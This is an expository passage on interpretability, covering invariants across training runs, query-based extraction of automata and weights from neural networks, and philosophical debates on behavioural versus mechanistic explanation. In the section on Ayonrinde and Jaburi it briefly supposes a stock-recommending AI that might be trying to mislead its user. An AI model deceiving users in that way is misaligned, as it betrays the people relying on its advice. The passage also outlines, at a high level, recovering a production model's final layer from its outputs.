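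Training runs do not always agree so closely. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53. One way to do this is to represent each number c as an angle of c/53 of a full turn. Adding the angles for 30 and 30 gives 60/53 of a turn, which is the same angle as 7/53, so the answer is 7. The method works equally well if every angle is multiplied by k, for any whole number k from 1 to 26. Each k is called a mode.

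In all three networks, a core appeared at the moment of grokking, and adding 1 to the answer rotated the core's state. But the networks used different modes and different numbers of them. "Adds by rotation" is therefore true of all three, but a more specific description, such as "adds by rotation with k = 5", could be true of only some of them.

The size of the core is not an invariant either. When training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks came to use nearly all 26 modes. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small. The cores grow because weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smaller when the computation is spread across more modes. If two modes contribute equally, using each at half strength gives ½² + ½² = ½, compared with 1 for using a single mode at full strength.

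### Cores in language models

Schiffman tested six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on ordinary text. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The key next to the cabinets". In each model, the core was a single direction in a late layer. Schiffman measured performance as the probability that a plural subject produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular subject does, so 0.5 is chance.

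Performance was at least 0.91 in every model with only the core left, and at most 0.25 without it. A score of 0.25 is far below chance, so the models without the core tended to choose the wrong verb, probably because the other noun in the phrase always had the opposite number. Reversing the core's value also reversed the choice. In the example about the key, the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

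When models from different families were given the same prompts, their positions along their respective cores had correlations between 0.62 and 0.94. Some correlation is expected because the method selects a direction that controls the choice of verb, so models with similar preferences will have correlated positions whatever mechanism produces them. The correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effect of the two nouns' grammatical number, but this control does not remove every similarity in the outputs.

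Indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, provides better evidence that the models share an internal step. Schiffman needed two cores for this task, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. When Schiffman altered the first core, a linear map from it to the second predicted on average 77% of the change at the end of the sentence. A map taken from a different model still predicted 60% after the two models' coordinates were aligned, but predicted nothing when the alignment was shuffled. Because the map relates two internal states, similar final answers alone do not explain why it transfers.

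### Rotations between training runs

If separately trained networks differ mainly in their coordinates, a rotation should turn one network's hidden vectors into another's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tests this on small transformers that check nested brackets and on nine training runs of the language model Pythia-70m.

The bracket networks had nearly the same outputs but different internals. McCann searched for the combination of swaps, rescalings and rotations that would bring the weights of two networks closest together. The largest average squared difference in any matrix was still at least 0.26, compared with a limit of 0.001 set in advance. Disabling individual components also had different effects, with correlations between networks of only 0.52 to 0.69.

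McCann then took a sparse autoencoder trained on one network's hidden vectors and applied it to another's. Its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average vector. To correct this, McCann found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of vectors on the same inputs. With the rotation, the autoencoder accounted for 97–99% of the variance in the bracket networks and 85–99% in Pythia. The rotations for Pythia looked random, as if each training run's coordinates were independent of the others'.

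This is evidence that the hidden vectors have a similar overall shape. It is weaker evidence about whether the networks have the same features, because in the bracket networks the autoencoder also accounted for 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. A high score therefore requires little more than matching covariances.

A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same inputs in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. So rotation accounts for only part of the difference between training runs, although the paper's title suggests that it accounts for all of it.

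Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. The directions that the autoencoders use to rebuild hidden vectors matched between Pythia runs with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, without any correction. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should scramble these directions too, leaving best matches of about 0.2.

### Equal performance with different geometry

Even measures that ignore rotation can separate networks that perform equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU neurons. The input is a point on a circle, and the network has to reproduce it. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and the four directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. The first direction can be at any angle φ.

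The output layer can recover the input exactly for any φ, because opposite neurons compute relu(z) and relu(−z), whose difference is z. All these networks therefore compute the same function. For the inputs at 0 and 90 degrees, the inner product of the hidden vectors is 0 when φ is 0, because the inputs activate different neurons, and ½ when φ is 45 degrees, because they share an active neuron. Rotations preserve inner products, so no rotation turns one set of hidden vectors into the other.

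The same effect appears in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce an image of a handwritten character at 180 different angles, leaving φ to chance. Among networks with 15 active neurons, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with φ (0.03). But the similarity between networks, measured by CKA, a common measure based on inner products, fell steeply as the difference in φ grew (a correlation of −0.91). When neurons respond to a fixed range of angles, the effect shrinks as the number of neurons grows, although training sometimes makes many neurons behave as if there were only four.

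This limits the value of Karasan's remedy. Rotating a model leaves its inner products unchanged, but some other changes that preserve its function alter them. Karasan also cites work by Nielsen and colleagues showing that language models with nearly identical output distributions can have dissimilar representations. Lee and Kondor's theorem does not rule this out, because its error bound can be large when the outputs agree only approximately.

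### Which invariants depend only on behaviour

Researchers found most of these invariants by reading weights, hidden vectors or slopes inside the network. This was necessary in some cases but not in others.

| What stayed the same | Networks compared | Do outputs determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner products of hidden vectors | Rotated copies of one language model | No |
| Tensor similarity for one layer | Any bilinear layers with the same function | Yes |
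| Predictions and sensitivities | Classifiers with and without imposed symmetry | Yes |
| Eigenvalues of the core | Three transformers trained on a Markov chain | Yes, if predicted probabilities are accurate |
| Addition by rotation | Three transformers trained on modular addition | No |
| A linear map between two cores | Six language models | Not known |

A table listing the modular sums of all 2,809 pairs of numbers has the same outputs as the three transformers but contains no rotations. "Adds by rotation" is therefore not functionally invariant. It holds across these training runs because training this architecture led to rotations each time. An investigator who saw only the outputs could not have ruled out the table.

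## Experiments that use only queries and outputs

Outputs alone can reveal a good deal of structure, especially if the investigator chooses each input based on earlier answers. The classic algorithm for this is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns the smallest finite-state machine with a given behaviour. The machine's states are the classes of histories that Myhill and Nerode defined.

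### Learning a machine by asking questions

L* relies on a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the unknown machine accepts a particular string. An equivalence query presents a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, which is a string that the hypothesis misclassifies.

L* keeps a table in which each row belongs to a history and each column to a continuation. An entry is 1 if the machine accepts the history followed by the continuation, and 0 otherwise. Histories with equal rows count as the same state until a new continuation separates them. Before it proposes a hypothesis, L* checks that the table is closed and consistent. In a closed table, adding one symbol to a listed history gives a row that some listed history already has, so every transition leads to a known state. In a consistent table, histories with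 equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to both, so every transition leads to only one state.

In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) run L* on a machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. At first L* uses only the empty continuation, which separates accepted strings from rejected ones, so its first hypothesis has two states. This hypothesis wrongly rejects bb, so L* adds this counterexample and its prefix b to the histories. The histories a and b now have equal rows because the machine rejects both, but they differ when a is appended, since the machine accepts aa and rejects ba. L* therefore adds the continuation a and proposes three states.

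The new hypothesis wrongly accepts bab. Once L* has added ba and bab, the histories b and ba have equal rows, although the machine accepts bb and rejects bab. Adding the continuation b separates them and gives four different rows:

| History | Followed by nothing | Followed by a | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four states record whether the numbers of a's and b's so far are even or odd. Working through the run by hand shows that it needs only 27 different membership queries, whereas comparing two four-state machines on every string of up to six symbols takes 127. The equivalence queries required more work. The teacher in this experiment answered each one by trying up to 500 random strings of ten symbols and checking every prefix, so confirming the last hypothesis took 5,000 comparisons.

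Mascherbauer and Aichernig also proved, in the proof checker Lean, that if a finite-state machine can produce the behaviour and all counterexamples are genuine, L* always stops and its answer never has more states than the smallest correct machine. The answer is certain to be correct only if the teacher never confirms a wrong hypothesis. Random testing cannot ensure this, so the learned machine may have too few states. In this run the result was correct, because a four-state machine for the language was already known and the learned machine also had four states.

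L* cannot recover any detail of a machine that its input-output behaviour does not determine. For example, if L* queried a machine that finds parity by counting modulo 4, it would return the two-state machine that has the same behaviour.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time, updating a vector at each step, so it works like a state machine with a continuous state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used such networks as teachers for the L* algorithm. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximated them using the network's internal vectors.

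Their method starts by putting all the vectors in one group. It then runs the hypothesis and the grouped network on the same strings, shortest first. If the network and the hypothesis classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. If one group corresponds to two states of the hypothesis, either the hypothesis is wrong or the group is too coarse. To find out which, the method takes a continuation that separates the two states in the hypothesis and runs the network on the extended strings. If the network contradicts the hypothesis, the method has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the group.

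The internal vectors guide the choice of inputs and determine when the search stops, but every counterexample is a fact about inputs and outputs that anyone can check without access to the vectors. Even when the grouping and the hypothesis agree, the network may differ from both.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated machines, it recovered within 30 seconds exactly the machine the network had been trained to imitate. To compare it with random sampling, Weiss and colleagues used two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters. Each new counterexample added one level of nesting to the machine L* built. In 400 seconds, the internal method reached a depth of eight for both networks, while random sampling reached depths of two and three. Random strings are rarely balanced, so a very simple machine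 agrees with the network on most of them.

The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One of the bracket networks had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, yet it accepted a string with unbalanced brackets. Another network, trained on simple email addresses, had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds the method found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But the method could not explain the email network as a whole. The method's last complete hypothesis had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings, perhaps because no small machine describes what the network had learned.

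### Testing without looking inside

A black-box version of the method has to search for counterexamples using outputs alone. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes an approach of this kind that won a competition. For one network, it extracted an eight-state machine with 100% accuracy, but a stronger search for counterexamples produced a machine with ten states. For another, it extracted an 18-state machine with an error rate of 0.0002%, but stronger testing still found many counterexamples and made the machine much larger. An explanation can therefore pass a large test set and still lack states that further queries would reveal.

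The method could not reduce every network in the competition to a finite machine. Three did not behave like finite-state machines, but machines learned from a limited number of counterexamples approximated them with error rates of at most 0.014%. Muškardin and colleagues found no useful structure in one network. L* would have run almost indefinitely on it, and letting the algorithm run longer did not improve accuracy.

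Some networks in the competition returned a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. For these, the researchers divided this range into 10 to 200 intervals and recorded only which interval each output fell in. This sorts outputs into distinct classes, which approximate agreement does not do, but it separates nearly equal outputs that fall on either side of a boundary.

Testing can establish with certainty how an unknown machine behaves if the investigator knows how large the machine can be. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the W-method, which constructs a finite set of tests from a hypothesis. The paper states that any black box that passes all the tests and has no more states than the hypothesis behaves identically to the hypothesis on every input. The number of tests grows only polynomially. A trained network's vectors can take a vast number of values,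 so there is usually no reason to assume such a limit on its number of states.

### Transformers

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to small one-layer transformers trained on seven languages. Because transformers do not carry a single state vector from one symbol to the next, the paper used the vector just before the output layer, which depends on the whole string so far.

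For five of the languages, the method recovered the intended machine in all three training runs. For parity, it recovered the machine in two of three runs, but nothing suggests that the transformers had learned parity in general. They were trained on 32-symbol strings, and their answers at the end of 100-symbol strings were right 46% of the time on average. The extracted machines predicted the transformers' outputs at that point only about half the time. The search had evidently stopped after checking short strings, on which the transformers did compute parity. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language, but the parity results show that it can also return that machine when the transformer has not learned it.

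In another experiment, extraction explained why transformers failed to learn the language of strings that contain only 1s. The researchers had trained them on valid strings alone. The extracted machine had no rejecting state, so it accepted every string, and it predicted the transformers' outputs perfectly. The transformers had not learned that a 0 makes a string invalid, because no training string contained a 0.

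Finite-state machines cannot recognise balanced brackets of unlimited depth, because they would need infinitely many states to count the open brackets. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars for such languages using only a network's yes-or-no answers. Their version of L* works on trees that pair each opening bracket with its closing one. To answer the i-th equivalence query, it draws

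n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random trees and looks for a disagreement. Suppose the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of trees. The probability that n(i) independent draws all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁽ⁱ⁾, which is less than δ/2ⁱ. Adding these probabilities over all the queries gives at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query needs 74 trees.

The guarantee depends on how the trees are sampled, so a hypothesis can meet it and still be wrong on every input that is rarely sampled, including inputs that matter in practice. The guarantee also covers only the queries that the learner makes to the network. An earlier method, which da Silva and Yovine used for comparison, queries the network only on well-formed strings and counts every other string as rejected. This method produced exactly the right grammar for a transformer trained on balanced brackets.

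But the only symbols were "(" and ")", so every well-formed string was balanced and the correct answer was always yes. A network that accepted every possible string would have led to the same grammar. When da Silva and Yovine also queried unbalanced strings, the transformer accepted 9,535 out of 12,001. The learner chose the strings partly on the basis of earlier answers, so this fraction is not an estimate of the transformer's overall error rate. It does show that the distinction between balanced and unbalanced strings had come from the restriction, not from the network.

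Da Silva and Yovine point out that the bracket languages they study generally have no unique smallest machine, so even complete knowledge of the behaviour would leave several equally small explanations.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method similar to L* for networks that return numbers. Its table has a row for each prefix, a column for each suffix and the network's numerical output in each cell. L* counts the different rows, while this method uses the table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows. A weighted automaton is a machine whose transitions multiply and add numbers. If the rank is finite, it equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton with the same behaviour as the network.

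The size of the table grows exponentially with the length of the strings. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues consider only one-layer transformers and have not tried the method on a real one.

### Recovering weights

Queries can also determine weights. For example, a network might have inputs a and b, one hidden ReLU neuron and adjustable pass-through weights. If b is fixed at 3 and the outputs at a = 0, 1, 5 and 6 are 3, 3, 5 and 6, the first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 1. The lines meet at a = 3, so the neuron's crease is there. If repeating the queries with b = 4 places the crease at a = 4, the crease runs along a = b.

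These eight answers show that the network computes max(a, b), but the network could still be f, g or h. A larger network has many creases, and the theorems on ReLU networks give conditions under which those creases determine all the weights up to swaps and rescalings.

In 2024, researchers showed that queries to a production language model could reveal its final layer up to a symmetry. This layer multiplies a hidden vector γ(x), with perhaps a few thousand entries, by a matrix Λ to produce a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. These lists of scores therefore lie in a space with no more dimensions than γ(x) has. As an investigator collects lists for more prompts, the number of linearly independent lists eventually stops growing, which reveals the number of entries in γ(x).

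The lists also determine the column space of Λ, and so Λ up to an invertible matrix. Further queries cannot remove this ambiguity, so the protocol determines only part of the weights. Lee and Kondor's theorem has the same ambiguity.

### A theory revised as observations arrive

L* revises its hypothesis after each counterexample but discards the intermediate hypotheses when it finishes. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one explanation of a model for as long as the model is in use. The explanation, which the paper calls a theory, must agree with the model on every recorded observation. When a new observation contradicts the theory, a procedure stated in advance must restore agreement. The maintainers must also document how they built and revised the theory so that outsiders can check their work. The proposal draws on constructive empiricism,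 a philosophy of science that requires theories to fit observable facts but not to describe what can't be observed.

The case study uses a small network that sorts abalones, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. Each observation includes the measurements, the predicted class, and feature scores from LIME, an attribution method that runs the network on random variations of the input. The theory groups observations by which features, at most three, have the highest positive scores. It then covers the observations in each group with boxes, which are rules such as "if the length and the weight lie in these ranges, the network predicts this class".

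A new observation can require a revision in three ways:

- If its combination of features is new, the procedure creates a group with a single box.
- If it lies outside all the boxes in its group, the procedure tries to extend a box of the same class, and otherwise creates a new one.
- If it lies in a box of the wrong class, the procedure dissolves that box and redistributes its observations.

If two observations have the same values for the selected features but different predicted classes, the procedure allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds the theory from the complete record. This never happened in the case study. After 4,177 observations and 187 revisions, the theory consisted of 20 boxes in 16 groups and agreed with the network on every observation.

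The theory is compact partly because LIME chooses the features for each input. With 20 boxes in 16 groups, at least 12 groups contain only one box, so the choice of features alone nearly determines the class. LIME makes that choice after the network has predicted a class, and it scores the features for that class, so nobody can use the theory to predict the class of a new abalone without first running the network. LIME also ran the network on 5,000 variations of each input, more than 20 million in total, and the theory does not have to match any of those outputs.

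The record does not determine a unique theory either. Suppose that, for some pair of features, the network assigns the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) to class A and (1, 1) to class B. No box can contain all three class A points without also containing (1, 1). If (2, 0) arrives before (0, 2), the procedure joins it to (0, 0) and gives (0, 2) its own box. In the opposite order, it joins (0, 2) to (0, 0) instead. Both theories fit all four observations, but only the first covers the point (1, 0). Müller and colleagues accept that several theories can fit the same record, would choose between them by usefulness, and guarantee nothing about unrecorded inputs.

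### Limits of querying

Recording more about each input does not make up for untested inputs. Nappa shows this for programs whose complete internal state is visible at every step. The investigator can tell all the visited states apart but has no information about transitions that the program did not make in the recorded runs. A proposed structure can therefore be refuted by these traces, but it may be incomplete even if it agrees with all of them.

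Without further assumptions, an investigator may have to try every input to be certain about a black box. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the number of queries needed in the worst case is proportional to the number of possible inputs. The bracket experiment by Weiss and colleagues used 28 symbols, which form about 3 × 10¹⁴ strings of length ten. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some pairs of networks compute different functions that no efficient set of queries can tell apart.

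Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same model can give two different traces under the same protocol. An investigator who can read the probabilities can avoid this by recording them. Otherwise, the investigator has to estimate them by repeating each query. After 10,000 repetitions, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.005, so probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 are only two standard errors apart.

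Agarwal and colleagues propose a test of whether a model's random outputs follow a known distribution. The number of samples it needs again grows exponentially with output length. The test is also supposed to accept, with high probability, every distribution closer than some distance ε and reject every one farther away. No finite number of samples is enough for this, because distributions on opposite sides of the threshold can be arbitrarily similar. A workable test needs a gap between the distances at which it must accept and those at which it must reject.

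A language model's answer depends on the earlier conversation as well as the current question. The same question can therefore get different answers, so a record of questions and answers alone does not define a function. Starting a new conversation for every question makes the answers comparable but misses any behaviour that appears only after a particular exchange. Treating the whole conversation as the input includes that behaviour, but the number of possible inputs then grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

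## Philosophical arguments on whether behaviour is enough

No queries can distinguish f from g, because both compute the maximum. Either outputs are too limited as evidence, or there is nothing more to explain about the two networks. Philosophers and psychologists debated this question for decades, mostly about minds and brains, before researchers asked it about neural networks.

Two practical tasks help to compare their arguments: predicting a network's output on inputs outside the protocol, and predicting what happens after an edit, such as setting a hidden neuron to zero. As descriptions of f, "start with a" and "start with b" give the same correct predictions on every input, but their predictions about edits differ. On (2, 5) with the neuron set to 0, "start with a" correctly predicts that f returns 2, while "start with b" wrongly predicts 5.

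### The case for behaviour

Multiple realisability is the thesis that systems with very different parts can share the same higher-level states. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain cannot be one particular brain state, since an octopus may feel pain with a very different brain. Zenon Pylyshyn's 1998 class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*, give everyday examples. The law of supply and demand holds whether people pay with coins or with codes sent over a network, so a description of the coins would leave it out. The size of a calculator's number registers can explain its rounding errors, and physically different calculators can have registers of the same size.

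By the same reasoning, an explanation of why a network returns 5 on (2, 5) should mention only what all networks that compute the maximum have in common. But multiple realisability supports leaving out detail and doesn't determine how much. Different networks can also realise the same algorithm, as f and h both realise "start with a". Putnam and Pylyshyn wanted explanations to describe internal states that different hardware can share, not only inputs and outputs.

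Another argument is that a difference no observation could reveal explains nothing. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reasoned this way against Newton's absolute space. If the whole universe were a few metres to one side, with all distances between things unchanged, nobody could notice, so he concluded that there would be no real difference. The difference between f and h seems to be of this kind, since it concerns only the units of one neuron's activation.

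The argument is weaker for f and g. Setting the neuron to 0 reveals a difference between them, so the argument favours output-based explanations only if edits do not count as observations. Even for f and h, edits have the same effect only if they are rescaled along with the neuron. Similarly, the shift in Leibniz's example would go unnoticed only if it also moved the measuring instruments.

In 1980 Bas van Fraassen defended a more cautious position, constructive empiricism. It holds that science aims for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they claim about observable things is true. Someone who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate. For example, Newton's mechanics fits the same observations whether we assume the solar system is at absolute rest or moving at a constant velocity. A constructive empiricist can use either version without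 believing that it describes the true motion. The proposal to maintain a revisable theory of a black box draws on this view.

Empirical adequacy requires more than matching recorded behaviour, because it also covers observable events that nobody has recorded. If all the recorded inputs are below 100, the function max(a, b) matches the network max(a, b) + relu(a − 100) on every one of them, but it is not an adequate theory of the network because the two differ when a exceeds 100. Constructive empiricism sets a standard for what a theory must get right about unseen inputs, but does not guarantee that the theory will meet it.

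Van Fraassen's empiricism also gives no special reason to ignore what happens inside a network. He counted as observable only what people can perceive without instruments. People can perceive neither a network's hidden values nor its outputs until a computer displays them, and the same computer can display both. An edited network also produces outputs, and an adequate theory of how the network responds to edits has to fit those outputs too.

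Van Fraassen held that an explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, a pragmatist view that Schuster and Boge (2025) describe in *How can we trust opaque systems?*. He did not reduce explanation to fitting the observations. Suppose someone asks why f returned 5 on (2, 5). A user who wants to know which input mattered can be satisfied with "because b is 5 and a is smaller". An engineer repairing the network may need to know that the hidden neuron added 3 to a. Constructive empiricism therefore allows explanations in terms of behaviour but does not require them.

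### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a system if it accounts only for the system's input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces that behaviour. For example, a program that adds in binary can match the answers of a schoolchild who adds decimal digits and carries, but it does not explain how the child finds them. In these terms, "start with b" is weakly equivalent to f, and "start with a" is strongly equivalent to it.

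According to Pylyshyn, establishing strong equivalence does not require researchers to open the system. Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few letters and then decide as fast as possible whether another letter was among them. If people compared this letter with one memorised letter at a time and stopped when they found a match, a list of four would take 2.5 comparisons on average when the letter was there and 4 when it was not. Each additional letter on the list would then add half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. Sternberg found that it added about the same to both, which suggests that people check the whole list even after finding a match.

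This inference assumes that more steps take more time. Pylyshyn accepts that every such measurement depends on a similar assumption that needs its own justification, and he thinks this is true in all sciences.

Another of Pylyshyn's examples shows how a regularity in behaviour can mislead. A box emits electrical pulses, and an observer notices that a double pulse usually comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the single pulse comes first. The box is sending English words in Morse code, where a single pulse is e, a double pulse is i and the longer pattern is c. The observer has discovered the spelling rule "i before e except after c", which has nothing to do with how the box works.

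The regularity would disappear if the box sent French. An explanation based on ordinary inputs can therefore fail on new ones because it describes the source of the inputs instead of the system. Investigators can correct this particular mistake by including French text in their tests, without looking inside the box.

Ned Block's 1981 lookup-table machine is a harder case because no input would expose it. The machine stores every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and gives the next reply from it. It converses as sensibly as a person, but Block held that it is not intelligent, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

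One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, strings of 100 letters and spaces, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the table would be too large to build even if only a tiny fraction of the strings made sense. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because the argument concerns what intelligence is.

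The objection matters more for explaining actual networks. If a network has far fewer weights than a table of its outputs would have entries, its size and behaviour together show that it is not simply storing the table, but they do not identify the mechanism it does use, since f and g are the same size.

Addition modulo 53 is small enough to store as a complete table. A machine that adds by turning an angle gives the same outputs as the table but responds differently to edits. Changing one entry in the table changes one answer, while giving the angle an extra 1/53 of a turn raises every answer by 1, with 52 becoming 0. Someone who explained the turning machine as a table would not expect one small change to affect every answer.

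A table that an investigator compiles from a trace is also weaker as an explanation than the description "adds by turning an angle". If the table contains only half of the sums, it does not predict the rest, while the description covers them all.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores visual images in a picture-like format or as abstract statements, called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data alone cannot settle the question. An experiment always tests a format together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the format.

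Anderson describes a theory by three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state. A transformation, T, turns one internal state into another, and decoding, D, turns a state into a response. In the simplest case, the response to S is D(T(E(S))). Now take a second format, and let c be a one-to-one translation from the first format into it that can be computed in both directions. The rival theory uses

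E* = c ∘ E, T* = c ∘ T ∘ c⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ c⁻¹.

Each c⁻¹ cancels the c before it, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. Wentworth's change of coordinates for the layers of a network uses the same construction.

Anderson's example is an experiment in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the rival theory, the mind stores a list of statements about the letter's lines, lengths and angles, and changes the recorded angles by the same small steps. Both theories predict that a greater tilt takes longer to correct. The rival process could turn the list into a grid, rotate it and turn it back, but it doesn't have to, because changing the angles directly has the same effect.

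A one-to-one translation between the two formats exists only if they preserve the same distinctions between stimuli. The networks f and h meet this condition, and the translation between them doubles the neuron's value. The networks f and g do not, because their hidden layers merge different inputs. Anderson's theorem therefore covers only some of the mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

Theories that give the same answers can still differ in their response times, so recording those times may distinguish them. Anderson argues that a rival theory can still mimic the original. It goes through corresponding steps, so the response times match if each step takes as long as the original one. Since a step may involve translating back and forth between the two theories' representations, the rival may need faster basic operations. Anderson noted that knowledge of the brain might rule out such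 operations, but did not think enough was known to do so.

Sternberg's result is open to the same kind of doubt. Anderson cites work by James Townsend on the difficulty of telling serial from parallel processing. Suppose people compare the new letter with all the memorised letters at once, but the comparisons share a fixed capacity. Each additional letter then slows all the comparisons, and the total time can grow by the same amount per letter as in a serial search. Response times can therefore rule out a theory only when combined with assumptions about how fast its steps can be.

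Response times do not help with f and g, because ordinary feedforward networks carry out the same operations on every input. Language models that write out their reasoning take longer on some questions, and the written steps are a further record. Pylyshyn accepts people's reports of their own thinking as evidence about intermediate steps, but warns that people may report what they think they did rather than what they did.

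Hayes-Roth (1978) replied to Anderson within the year in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, arguing that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions and that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal credibility just because it can account for data that support image models. This point is persuasive, since the theorem shows that a mimicking process exists but gives no reason to think the mind uses it. Anderson partly agrees, and allows simplicity and efficiency as further grounds for choosing between theories.

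Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, similarly defends realism about mental representations by arguing that the possibility of a rival hypothesis does not show that the facts are inherently indeterminate. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that choosing between computational models requires each type of computational state to correspond to a type of brain state, so researchers must study mental procedures together with the brain processes that realise them.

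A later dispute about mental images shows how a new measurement can constrain a theory without ruling it out. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to memorise a map, imagine it, and move their attention from one place to another. People took longer when the places were farther apart on the map, and many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in space. Pylyshyn's group then asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and another coming on elsewhere, and the time they took no longer depended on the distance. Pylyshyn concluded that the earlier pattern came from what people know about scanning a real map. By Anderson's theorem, a picture theory can accommodate this result too, but it needs an additional process that jumps from place to place.

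Anderson's construction also extends to edits if one translates them too, so that setting the state to s in one theory corresponds to setting it to c(s) in the other. But an edit that is simple in one format can be complicated in the other. Filling in a single cell of the grid, for example, may require several new statements in the list to describe the extra dot. Edits can therefore distinguish between formats if the investigator decides beforehand which edits count as simple. In a network, single neurons are a convenient choice, but not always the natural one, as the freedom to rotate a transformer's residual stream shows.

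### Matching the steps inside a network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) in effect require strong equivalence for neural networks. They think a trained network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over its learned representations. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and think researchers should try to extract it.

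An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also concerns the steps in between. Suppose an explanation assigns the values sᵢ to layer i, where the network's actual values are xᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a dataset to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer, for every input in the dataset.

"Start with a" gives hidden values that match those of f, but not those of g or h. Under a literal reading of the definition, a good explanation of f is a poor explanation of its rescaled copy. One could translate between scales before comparing the values, but the permitted translations would have to be restricted, because Sutter and colleagues showed that unrestricted translations can match almost any algorithm to a network.

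Ayonrinde and Jaburi object to purely behavioural explanations mainly because there are too many possible inputs. Such an explanation must either leave out large parts of the input space or group many inputs together, and either way it is likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Their example is an AI that recommends a stock. Its record of good predictions is one reason to trust it, but a user may also want to know what the recommendation is based on, especially if the AI could be trying to mislead.

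Their own definition is open to the same objection, because it also refers to a set of data. In the network max(a, b) + relu(a − 100), the extra neuron is 0 whenever a is at most 100. If the data contain only such inputs, an explanation that always gives this neuron the value 0 matches every layer perfectly on the data. But when a = 101 and b = 0, the explanation predicts 101 and the network returns 102. Reading the neuron's weights would have revealed the problem.

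Matching the hidden values helps more with predicting the effects of edits, but it is still not enough. Suppose two neurons always have the same value on the data, but only one affects the output. An explanation that attributes the effect to the wrong neuron gives the right values throughout the network on this data, but makes wrong predictions when someone changes either neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also require the explanation to have the right causal structure at each stage.

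Perfect faithfulness is easy to achieve if an explanation can be as long as the computation. A log of every calculation the network makes on an input matches all its steps and shows that they lead to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider such a log a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want explanations that compress the computation in a way people can understand.

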